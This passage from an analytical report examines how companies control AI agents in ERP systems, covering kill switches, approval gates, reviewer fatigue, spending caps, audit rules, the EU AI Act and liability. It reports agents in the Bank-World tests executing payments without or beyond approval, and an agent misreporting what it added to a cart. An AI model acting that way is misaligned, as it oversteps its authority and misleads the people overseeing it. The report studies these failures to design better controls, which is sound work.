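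The withdrawal could also happen halfway through a job. An agent might have entered a goods receipt but not the invoice, or sent a payment without recording the bank's reply. Staff would then have to list the unfinished work and reconcile it, as they would after stopping the agent themselves.

### How many companies can stop their agents?

The main survey evidence comes from Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data and so benefits from concern about the subject. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report*, published in July 2026, covers 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, most of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They described their own organisations' controls in the second quarter of 2026, and Kiteworks didn't check their answers independently.

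The report puts the share of organisations with a kill switch, a control for shutting down an AI agent on demand, at 30 per cent in some places and 21 per cent in others. According to a note, the 30 per cent figure refers to a formal, documented ability to stop an agent, as distinct from automated session termination. The 21 per cent figure may refer to automated mechanisms, but the report doesn't make this clear. ITPro repeats the corresponding figure of 79 per cent without a kill switch, but describes it as the share without a tested capability, which is a different measure.

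Both figures probably overstate the problem, because they include organisations that don't use AI. Only 64 per cent of respondents' organisations had AI in production. If all the kill switches were in those organisations, 47 per cent of them would have one on the higher figure and 33 per cent on the lower, so more than half would still lack one.

Kiteworks also reports that 23 per cent of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. This is hard to reconcile with the much larger share that had no such ability. Sixty-nine per cent of all organisations had no monitoring of their AI systems' behaviour, which suggests that many would be slow to notice a problem. The survey doesn't separate ERP agents from chatbots and other AI systems. Many large organisations probably couldn't confidently stop an agent, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

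### What commercial kill switches do

Several security companies now sell products to fill this gap. According to DQ Channels, CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut it off from the company's network. It also keeps a record of each action. At launch, the product stopped agents at a gateway, a checkpoint through which their traffic passes. CrowdStrike planned to add a way to end the agent's program on the computer where it runs.

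JetStream Security says its product can withdraw a single agent's access rights while other agents keep working, and that administrators can restore those rights later. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports these claims but no independent test. The announcement also doesn't explain what happens to requests already in a queue or documents the agent has already posted.

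*The Agentic Kill Switch* (Shah, 2026), published on Straiker's own website, claims that the company has the industry's first AI kill switch and can take agents offline in seconds. Speed is useful, but at 30 invoices a minute, stopping an agent in two seconds instead of ten makes a difference of only four invoices, and the 200 in the queue matter much more.

These products could make it easier to block an agent and revoke its access, particularly in companies that run many agents from different suppliers. They are less likely to help with an embedded agent whose traffic never leaves the ERP vendor's cloud. None of the three descriptions shows that the product can hold an ERP queue, cancel a payment run or find out from the bank which payments went through.

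## Which controls do organisations use, and how well do they work?

Some controls are meant to prevent errors, others to find them afterwards, and a stop procedure limits damage that an agent is already doing. Software that checks every action has the best measured results, while people who approve a long series of requests catch few errors. Most of the measurements come from coding tools and other business software, and several come from the companies that built the controls.

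An agent's action typically meets the controls in this order:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rights | Actions the agent has no permission for | Mistakes in permitted actions | Upkeep of roles, and jobs the agent can't finish |
| Autonomy by transaction class | Risky actions without review | Actions in the wrong class | Delays in the strict classes |
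| Fixed rules | Breaches of a known rule | Errors that no rule describes | Writing the rules and clearing false alarms |
| Approval gate | Errors that the reviewer notices | Errors that look plausible | Staff time and delay |
| Spending and rate caps | Very large total losses | Errors below the cap | Genuine work held up on busy days |
| Logging | Nothing by itself, but it helps staff find the cause | Anything nobody reads | Storage and reading time |
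| Reconciliation | Errors that would otherwise stay in the books | Damage that has already left the company | Staff time |

### Narrow rights

The agent in the pack-size example was able to change the pack size in 40 material records. If its account had allowed it to change only prices, the ERP system would have rejected the new pack sizes. A clerk would then have had to enter any genuine pack-size changes by hand, which is the main drawback of this control.

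A company can also limit how long an agent's access rights last. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions. For example, an agent could get permission to edit supplier records for one job and lose it when the job ends. The agencies also say that an agent shouldn't be able to change its own rights.

Keeping an agent's rights narrow takes more work in a company with several ERP systems, because the company has to set up and review the agent's role in each system it uses. Forrester's *Agentic ERP Won’t Scale Until CIOs Control The Proof* cites a survey in which only 7 per cent of ERP decision-makers ran a single installation.

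### Different limits for different transactions

A company can allow an agent more freedom with some transactions than others. TechTarget's *AI agents need boring rules to do useful work* argues that autonomy can't be a single setting. An agent can summarise customer feedback in many acceptable ways, but a payment or a month-end close has to give the same result under the same conditions. The six agencies suggest classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and whether they can be reversed.

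For the pump maker, the classes could look like this:

| Transaction class | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | List the invoices due this week | Act alone |
| Internal drafts | Prepare a purchase requisition | Act alone |
| Small postings that are easy to reverse | Match a customer's payment to an invoice | Act alone, with spot checks |
| Commitments to outsiders | Order 400 bearings | Act after approval |
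| Master data | Change a pack size or bank account | Propose a change, with evidence |
| Payments | Pay a supplier €4,800 | Prepare the payment only |

Pan and Hou tested this approach with 537 real tasks on their platform for chain businesses. Simple look-ups ran without review. For most changes, a second model reviewed the plan first, and the riskiest tasks were also checked afterwards. A person had to confirm actions that the software scored as medium or high risk.

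With a single agent and no such controls, 12.8 per cent of high-risk actions went ahead without review. The full system reduced this to 0.5 per cent, but it rose to 6.3 per cent when Pan and Hou removed the reviewing model. These figures don't measure whether the reviewer was right. The task success rate also rose from 62.4 to 88.9 per cent, which is better evidence of a benefit.

Applying the strictest checks to every task was no safer than matching the checks to each task's risk. It took 42 seconds and cost $0.098 per task on average, compared with 22 seconds and $0.041 for the risk-based checks. However, the system initially misclassified about 3.4 per cent of tasks, and the reviewing model raised false objections 5 to 8 per cent of the time.

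Pan and Hou calculate risk from four values between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.35 × type of action + 0.25 × number of records + 0.25 × crossing of organisational boundaries + 0.15 × past failure rate

A batch change scores 0.7 for type of action, so the pack-size job would score at most 0.495 overall if it stayed within one part of the company and similar jobs had never failed. The strictest checks start above 0.60, so the job's score would not trigger them, even though the paper says elsewhere that they are meant for batch changes.

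The formula also leaves out the amount of money involved, which may matter less on a platform for schedules and training. In an ERP system, a payment of €500,000 would score the same as one of €500. A company that adopted this method would need to account for the amount and for whether the action can be reversed.

An agent shouldn't set the risk level of its own task, whatever method is used to classify risk. Pan and Hou don't let the agent doing a task lower that task's risk level. The six agencies likewise want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval.

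### Fixed rules

Fixed rules, such as a minimum order quantity or a list of approved suppliers, would probably catch many of the mistakes that agents made in the Odoo tests.

*FinRobot* (2025) describes how its developers used 250 past records to rebuild a reimbursement process, the kind of finance work companies do in ERP systems. They added automatic checks against tax systems and internal standards when someone submits an invoice. According to their figures, the invoice error rate fell from 12.6 to 0.8 per cent, and processing time fell from 2.5 days to 4.25 hours. They also changed the approval steps, so the checks may not explain the whole improvement, and nobody seems to have confirmed the figures independently.

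An agent can also follow a rule and still do the wrong thing. TechTarget gives the example of a supplier approved in one region but not another. A rule that checks only whether the supplier is on the approved list would allow an order from the wrong region. Rules also depend on correct records, and 65 per cent of ERP adopters told Forrester that data accuracy was complex.

False alarms can take up a lot of staff time. If a rule wrongly held 3 per cent of a company's 20,000 monthly invoices, and each took five minutes to clear, staff would spend 50 hours a month releasing them. They would probably ask for a looser rule, which would let more errors through.

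### Binding an approval to one payment

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person accepts it. *Bank-World* (2026) tested whether agents respect such gates in banking tasks. The agents had to send a request to a review queue and wait for approval of a particular action and amount.

| Model | Attempts in which the agent carried out the action | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
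|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64 | 17: 12 without approval, 5 above the approved amount |
| Sol | 63 | 13: 8 without approval, 5 below the approved amount |
| Opus | 61 | 11, all without approval |
| Grok | 67 | 0 |

In one attempt, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 although it was authorised to transfer only $43,650. The figures cover only nine tasks, so the models could rank differently on other tasks. Still, telling an agent to wait for approval is a weak control if the agent can make the payment anyway.

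The finance news site PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. For the pump maker's €4,800 payment, this could work as follows:

1. The agent proposes paying €4,800 to the bearing supplier for a particular invoice.
2. A separate approval program shows the treasurer the amount, the supplier and the bank account. It takes the supplier's details from the ERP system, so the treasurer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.
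3. The treasurer accepts. The program records an approval that is valid for one payment with exactly those details, until the end of the day.
4. Just before the payment leaves, the payment program compares it with the approval. It refuses to pay if the amount, recipient or account differs, or if an earlier payment has already used the approval.

The agent must have no permission to create or edit approvals and no other route to the bank. The approval must also include the account number. If it named only the supplier, someone could change the supplier's bank details after the treasurer approved the payment, and the money would go to the new account.

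This method would have blocked all 41 of the payments and other actions that broke the rule in *Bank-World*. But it can't stop a wrong payment that the treasurer has approved. It also adds work, because even a small correction to the amount needs a new approval.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals a day and 2 per cent are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the 20 errors stops 14 and lets 6 through. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers may catch fewer than 70 per cent.

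One reason is approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In a study of its coding agent, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

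Anthropic used this study to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so a low figure supported its argument. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage a real project. An accountant accountable for a payment would probably read approval requests more carefully.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and corrected 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

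Applying these rates to the 20 daily errors gives a rough idea of the range:

| Share of errors caught | Basis | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumption | 6 |
| 39% | Hidden mistakes in code | 12 |
| 13.6% | Dangerous commands, whole study | 17 |
| 5% | Dangerous commands after 50 or more requests | 19 |

These experiments didn't involve purchase orders or invoices, so the lower rows indicate a risk but don't predict how often it would occur with those documents. A company could measure how often its own reviewers accept errors by occasionally adding a request with a known error and ensuring that it isn't carried out if a reviewer approves it.

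Careful checking also takes time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Even at two minutes each, checking 1,000 proposals a day would take more than 33 hours, the full working time of at least four people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than people can properly review, and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

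A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers share the same mistaken belief, as colleagues often do and as all three reviewers at Citibank did. If two people each caught 70 per cent of errors independently, only about two of the 20 would get through, but shared beliefs would raise that number.

A better display may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display for reviewing an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test, a participant believed the agent's report that it had put three items in a shopping cart when it had added only two.

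The wording of an approval request can still affect how well review works. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request lacked enough detail about what would happen. A buyer would learn very little from "Update 40 material records", but would have a reason to stop at "Change the pack size from 12 to 1, which raises the cost per unit from €5 to €60".

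Companies may also get better reviews by asking for fewer of them. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent presented but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Suppose software could pick out the 100 riskiest of the 1,000 proposals, and these contained 15 of the 20 errors. A reviewer with enough time to catch 90 per cent of those 15 would stop 13 or 14, about as many as a reviewer who read all 1,000 proposals and caught 70 per cent of the 20 errors.

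How much review an agent needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

The reviewer's knowledge of the task also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers corrected 57 per cent of the hidden mistakes and beginners corrected 17 per cent, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. An experienced buyer may therefore review purchase orders better than someone who mainly knows the agent.

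*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it. It recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the underlying work.

Software can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total by less than one percentage point. However, these commands were clearly dangerous. A similar check might miss an incorrect pack size of 1, because that value is normal for some materials. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

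### Caps on spending and speed

A cap limits how much an agent or an automatic job may spend or change in a given time. Suppose the manufacturer limits automatic purchase orders to €1 million a day. The €480,000 needed for the correct orders would pass. With the wrong pack size, each order costs €144,000:

| Wrong orders | Total for the day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €144,000 | Sent |
| 6 | €864,000 | Sent |
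| 7 | €1,008,000 | The seventh order is over the limit, so the system blocks it |

The excess would be €792,000 instead of €5.28 million. A lower limit of €600,000 would let through four wrong orders and reduce the excess to €528,000, but it would also block genuine orders on any day more than 25 per cent busier than this one.

The cap has to apply to the release of orders. A spending limit on the agent's account would not have stopped them, because the agent only changed the pack sizes and the planning run created the orders. The company also has to decide what happens after the cap blocks orders. If the remaining orders waited until the limit reset at midnight, six more would go out every day and the last four would leave on the seventh day. It would be safer to hold all automatic orders until someone has found the cause.

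Applying the limit to the planning run's total before sending any orders would hold all 40, with little disruption if none of them has to go out immediately.

A rate limit caps the number of actions rather than their value. The agent that began misreading invoices at 10:00 posted 30 a minute, or 450 by 10:15. With a limit of 150 an hour, it would have posted 150 by then. The company receives about 950 invoices a working day, or roughly 120 an hour, so this limit would rarely delay normal work. The six agencies also recommend rate limits, partly because such limits can interrupt tasks that run for too long.

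Caps do little to stop small errors that continue for months. If an agent ordered €2,000 too much every day, it would never reach the €1 million limit but would waste about €500,000 over 250 working days.

The agent's running costs may also need a cap. Forrester advises companies to insist on hard limits and on measuring usage themselves, because ERP suppliers increasingly charge for AI by use. It reports that Uber used up its AI budget within months after engineers adopted a coding agent.

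### Logs and reconciliation

Forrester wants the evidence for each action to include the information staff need for a repair, and to show who approved the action and who is responsible for the result. The six agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

The agencies also warn that agents' logs can be large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. If nobody reads the logs, a company may learn about an error from a supplier. Some events, such as changes to more than ten material records in an hour, should therefore alert a named person directly.

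Reconciliation can find errors that every earlier control missed, but often too late to prevent the loss. Doing some of it daily, instead of waiting for the monthly close, helps find errors sooner. For example, comparing new orders with normal spending would have revealed the pack-size error the morning after the planning run.

For small transactions, staff can check a random sample. If 2 per cent of an agent's postings are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. Sampling can reveal that a problem exists, but staff still have to find the other wrong postings.

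### Adoption and effect

A control can provide little protection if users turn it off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of its coding agent's users had at some point turned off permission requests or chosen not to be asked again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A survey that recorded only whether the product had an approval gate would miss this.

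The Kiteworks survey has a similar limit, because it counts the controls companies say they have, not the errors those controls prevent. TechTarget reports that Salesforce's early customers asked for more detailed control over their agents, and that Salesforce is adding testing tools, human checkpoints and stronger authentication. This is evidence of demand for controls, but it doesn't yet show how well they work.

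Engineers at the payroll-software company Gusto use Anthropic's automatic check in their coding work, and it has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check works, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm and how many were legitimate.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison comes closer to measuring how well the controls work, but users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

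Pan and Hou's comparison is more useful because they removed one control at a time and measured what changed. A company could do something similar on a copy of its ERP system by running the same tasks with and without each control.

### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

The six agencies recommend starting with limited access and increasing an agent's independence gradually. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises starting with tightly limited pilots, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The centre also wants organisations to decide beforehand who owns the agent, who approves its access and who reviews incidents.

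For an ERP agent, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Changes records in a copy of the ERP system | It breaks no forbidden limits, and staff can stop it and reverse its postings |
| Shadow mode | Reads live records and says what it would do, while staff do the work | Over a full month, including the close, its error rate is no higher than theirs |
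| Approval | Prepares live actions for a person to accept | Reviewers catch most planted errors, and few proposals need correction |
| Limited autonomy | Acts alone on one transaction class, under a cap | The company adds another class only if spot checks and reconciliation stay within the agreed error rate |

Shadow mode is expensive because people still do all the work and someone has to compare the results. It also can't show how suppliers or other agents would react to the agent's actions. But it is the safest way to test an agent on real, untidy records.

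A company also needs to check enough transactions to judge an agent's error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 correct transactions in a row, assuming errors are independent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent). An agent that processes 950 invoices a day could reach that number in just over three days, though those days might not include a month-end or an unusual supplier. An agent that handles 40 pack-size changes a month would need more than six years.

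The result also applies only to the version the company tested. A new language model or a change in the agent's instructions could introduce different mistakes, so the agent should go back at least one stage. The agencies also recommend reducing an agent's autonomy after failures.

### When can a company remove human oversight?

The six agencies are the most cautious, and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out payroll and payments to suppliers. It may also rule out some work that looks routine, such as updating pack sizes, because one wrong number can lead to orders worth millions of euros.

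Forrester would allow more, but in steps. It tells companies to expand now their use of agents that only give advice, and to require full traceability when agents act under supervision. It says companies should wait to allow autonomous execution until they can prove that someone is responsible for exceptions, that they have evidence for auditors and that rollback works.

SAP lets customers decide whether to keep human oversight of an agent. Manos Raptopoulos, a member of its extended board, told an audience in Mumbai that a person stays involved until the customer is sure that the agent does its task properly. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald quotes him as saying that the customer might then "remove human oversight and render a process completely autonomous".

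Raptopoulos also said that an agent can't have access to an SAP system until it has been verified. A "verified agent" has to be observable and traceable, so people can see how it works and reconstruct the steps behind an action. These qualities help a company investigate mistakes, but they don't show how often the agent makes them, so verification doesn't prove that the agent can work alone.

Poor data is another reason for caution. Deccan Herald reports an SAP survey in which 76 per cent of organisations had problems with incomplete data and 67 per cent with low-quality data. An agent that does well in one subsidiary may do badly in another with worse records.

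SAP's position is reasonable for frequent, small transactions that staff can easily reverse, such as matching customers' payments to invoices. A company can collect enough results to measure the error rate, and spot checks can replace approval of every posting. Approval may add little protection for these transactions if reviewers accept nearly everything.

For supplier bank details and large payments, the agencies' caution makes more sense. A company may handle too few of them to prove an agent is reliable, and one mistake could lose more money than the agent saves in years. Keeping a person in the process protects the company only if that person has enough time and knowledge to refuse a payment.

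## Who answers for an agent's errors under law and audit rules?

A company that uses an AI agent is usually responsible for the agent's errors, even if another firm supplied it. Accounting rules require many companies to show that their controls would catch a serious mistake in the accounts. A customer or supplier may also be able to hold the company to what its agent said or ordered. Few of these rules mention AI agents, and there seems to be no published ruling on a wrong order or payment by an ERP agent.

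### Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, covers public companies' internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep serious errors and fraud out of their published accounts. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains the section's two main parts. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these controls. Section 404(b) requires the company's independent auditor to evaluate them separately, though smaller public companies are exempt.

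Under this law, management has to judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, could get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time. If there is, the company has to report a material weakness. A single wrong posting doesn't break the law. A repair invoice posted as €8,400 instead of €4,800 would hardly matter to a large company, but an agent entering the tax twice on thousands of invoices might matter.

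The law protects the accuracy of the accounts, so it covers only part of the damage an agent can do. If the manufacturer in the pack-size example buys far too many cases but records the goods and debts correctly, it has wasted money without misstating its accounts. Valuing each unit in stock at €60 instead of €5 would be an accounting error.

Fewer companies may soon need the auditor's evaluation of their controls. The SEC now requires it for its largest category of public companies and for a middle category below it. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting the requirement to the largest category and raising that category's threshold from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly traded shares, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, cites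 the SEC's estimate that about 60 per cent of the companies now subject to the requirement would become exempt. The proposal wasn't final in early November, according to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026). Management would still have to assess the controls, but many companies would no longer need an outsider to check that assessment.

### Why an agent is harder to test

An auditor tests whether a control would work as designed and whether it worked in practice. Suppose the control is a rule that blocks invoices more than 2 per cent above the order price. The auditor can enter one invoice 1 per cent above the order price and another 3 per cent above it, see which one the system blocks, and check that nobody changed the rule during the year. The rule will treat the next such invoice the same way.

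An agent might handle two similar invoices differently, so one correct result is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A correct result in March is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform in September if the model's supplier updated it in June.

The most detailed guidance comes from COSO, a committee of five US accounting and auditing bodies. Companies use its 2013 framework more than any other to evaluate their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to language models and agents. It advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence.

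How much evidence a company needs depends on whether management relies on the AI. Suppose an agent matches ledger entries to the supporting documents:

| What the reviewer does | Does management rely on the AI? | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the posting after looking only at the agent's result | Yes | The prompt, settings and model version, the reasons for the sample, how staff resolved exceptions, and enough records to show that the control worked |
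| Repeats the matching for all entries or a sample, and documents the review | No | Possibly less |

The company must either have staff repeat all the agent's matching, and lose most of the time it hoped to save, or prove that the agent is reliable. Repeating only a sample takes less time, but a small sample can easily miss a 2 per cent error rate.

COSO allows an agent to post without approval in some cases. In its example, the agent posts a match only if its confidence score is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy, and everything else goes to a person. Several people have to approve any change to the threshold, and staff sample the results afterwards. Whoever can change the agent's settings shouldn't also approve its output.

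COSO gives another illustration, without naming a company, of how an agent can misstate the accounts by leaving something out. A model recorded expected costs based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model stopped recording the monthly cost. Accountants noticed when they compared the month's spending with normal levels, but the close took longer and the next month needed an adjustment. A reviewer who checked only the entries the model proposed would have missed the omission.

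COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure". A company could set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leaks and other measures instead of using pass or fail. That is realistic for software whose output varies, but an acceptable error rate doesn't limit the size of each error, and one very large wrong invoice could matter more than a hundred small ones.

COSO's guidance on generative AI isn't law. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends treating it as an addition to COSO's 2013 framework, not as a rulebook, and advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be enough. A company that waits until the audit may find that nobody kept the prompts or recorded the model version, and by then it can't recreate them.

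### What audit regulators have said

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has given little specific direction on AI. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on using AI responsibly (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Six months later, auditors, investors and lawmakers were still asking the board to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

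The board has updated its standards for technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA, the professional body for California's accountants, notes that the changes explicitly exclude AI. There is also no formal safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect an audit firm from criticism. Firms assume that the older standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly.

Those older standards still apply to a company that uses agents. PCAOB staff guidance on the reliability of outside information refers to the auditor's duty to understand how a company initiates, authorises, processes, records and reports certain transactions. An auditor could hardly do this for a purchase without knowing which steps an agent carried out.

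International standard-setters have gone slightly further, though they too have focused on auditors' own tools. In November 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published the first of four planned guides to AI in audits. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the guide adds no new requirements. The board has also proposed a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital records.

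### Which ERP work the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties for business software to uses it classes as high-risk. Two of these occur in ERP systems: recruiting or managing staff, and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The classification depends on the use, so the same agent could be high-risk in the personnel department but not in purchasing.

| ERP task | Is it likely to be high-risk? |
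|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Deciding on promotions or evaluating employees' performance | Yes |
| Assessing whether a private customer can have credit | Yes |
| Assessing a large company's credit | Usually not |
| Calculating wages from recorded hours | Usually not |
| Ordering bearings or posting invoices | Usually not |

The rules may cover a credit check on a sole trader, because a sole trader is an individual. They may also cover an agent that assigns shifts based on employees' behaviour or personal traits.

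Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act also refers to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell employees before it uses a high-risk system at work. If it suspects a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A company that builds its own recruitment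 agent generally takes on the provider's duties too.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. Even then, they usually wouldn't cover a purchasing agent that ordered millions of euros' worth of unwanted bearings, because the Act classes uses by their effect on people's safety and rights. A company could still use Article 14 as a checklist for its payment agents.

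### The kill-switch bills

Several proposals in 2026 dealt with stopping AI systems, but they were mainly about the most advanced models. ITPro describes three bills in the US Congress:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July with support from both parties, would make developers slow, suspend or shut down systems that risk causing catastrophic damage.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.
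- The AI Emergency Button Act, introduced by the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr on 24 September, is meant to keep humans in control of complex AI systems.

None of them had become law by early October. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, also called the AI Emergency Button Act.

The first bill would bind developers, so it would not require the pump maker to be able to stop its own purchasing agent. The second bill could matter more to ordinary companies, because auditors and customers may start to expect a company to follow a government standard even when the law doesn't require it.

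In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government rejected it, so it places no duty on anyone. Its reasons, according to TechRadar, were that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

The same article cites Article 55 of the EU AI Act as a different approach. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep assessing risks, protect their models against attack and report serious incidents. These duties also fall on the provider, not on a company that only uses such a model in its ERP system.

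### What a company owes customers and suppliers

An employer is generally liable for harm that a human employee causes while doing the job, but may escape liability if the employee was acting entirely for private purposes. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, an Australian law firm's analysis, explains that this defence may not help with an AI agent, because in law the agent is an IT system, not an employee or a person who can represent the company. The firm therefore considers it safest for a company to assume that it will be liable for whatever its agent does, even if the agent "goes rogue".

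The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about bereavement fares. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument. The decision is a limited guide to ERP agents because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind courts, and because it concerned a chatbot's false statement. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company must honour an order that an agent placed by mistake.

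The 15 orders that suppliers confirmed in the pack-size example would raise that question. A supplier would probably argue that it had no reason to doubt an order from the manufacturer's own system. The manufacturer might reply that an order for twelve times the usual quantity was obviously a mistake. Mallesons mentions a Singaporean case about mistakes in automated transactions but says the case law is limited. It knew of no Australian case about liability for AI agents.

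A company may also be liable for using an agent carelessly. Mallesons expects courts to consider what safeguards and human oversight the company had, particularly if someone suffers injury or property damage. It warns that replacing a person with an agent without proper testing could sometimes amount to negligence. Test results and approval records could therefore help a company defend itself as well as satisfy its auditor.

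Buying the agent from a supplier doesn't normally shift this responsibility. Gaetano's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* cites a paper by Warden AI, which sells assurance for AI systems. According to that paper, an organisation is legally responsible for its AI's decisions even when it uses another firm's tool. The company may be able to recover some of its loss from the supplier, depending on their contract. Before signing, the company should check whether the contract covers wrong postings and payments, whether it caps compensation, and whether the supplier has to hand over its logs after an error.

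### Whom managers blame

The law may hold the company responsible, but somebody inside it still has to prevent the error and repair the damage. Managers don't agree on who that is. In 2026 researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for an AI system's serious mistake. Entrepreneur reports these approximate shares:

| Who should answer for the mistake | Share |
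|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | One-quarter |
| That employee's manager | One-quarter |
| The company's risk team | One-quarter |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Unsure | 10% |

The survey measures opinion about AI in general, and respondents might answer differently about a payment that a named treasurer had approved. But if Anna's purchasing agent orders the wrong bearings, Anna, her manager and the risk team could each reasonably expect one of the others to have checked the order.

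Many companies haven't formally assigned responsibility for AI either. According to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, a 2025 Wharton report found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. In a separate survey of 2,025 office workers in the US and Britain, a third didn't know whom to contact about an AI problem.

How a company describes its agents can also affect who feels responsible. Gaetano reports an experiment that compared calling AI an "employee" with calling it a tool. Among managers whose organisations had already given AI agents a formal place, the word "employee" lowered the share of accountability they assigned to the manager by about 9 percentage points and raised the share they assigned to the AI system by about 8 points. This shift is unhelpful because an AI system can't pay compensation or explain itself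 to an auditor under oath.

### When several agents make one payment

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several agents share a task. In one such scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, fragmented logs obscure the cause of a wrong payment, so the company struggles to explain what happened, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

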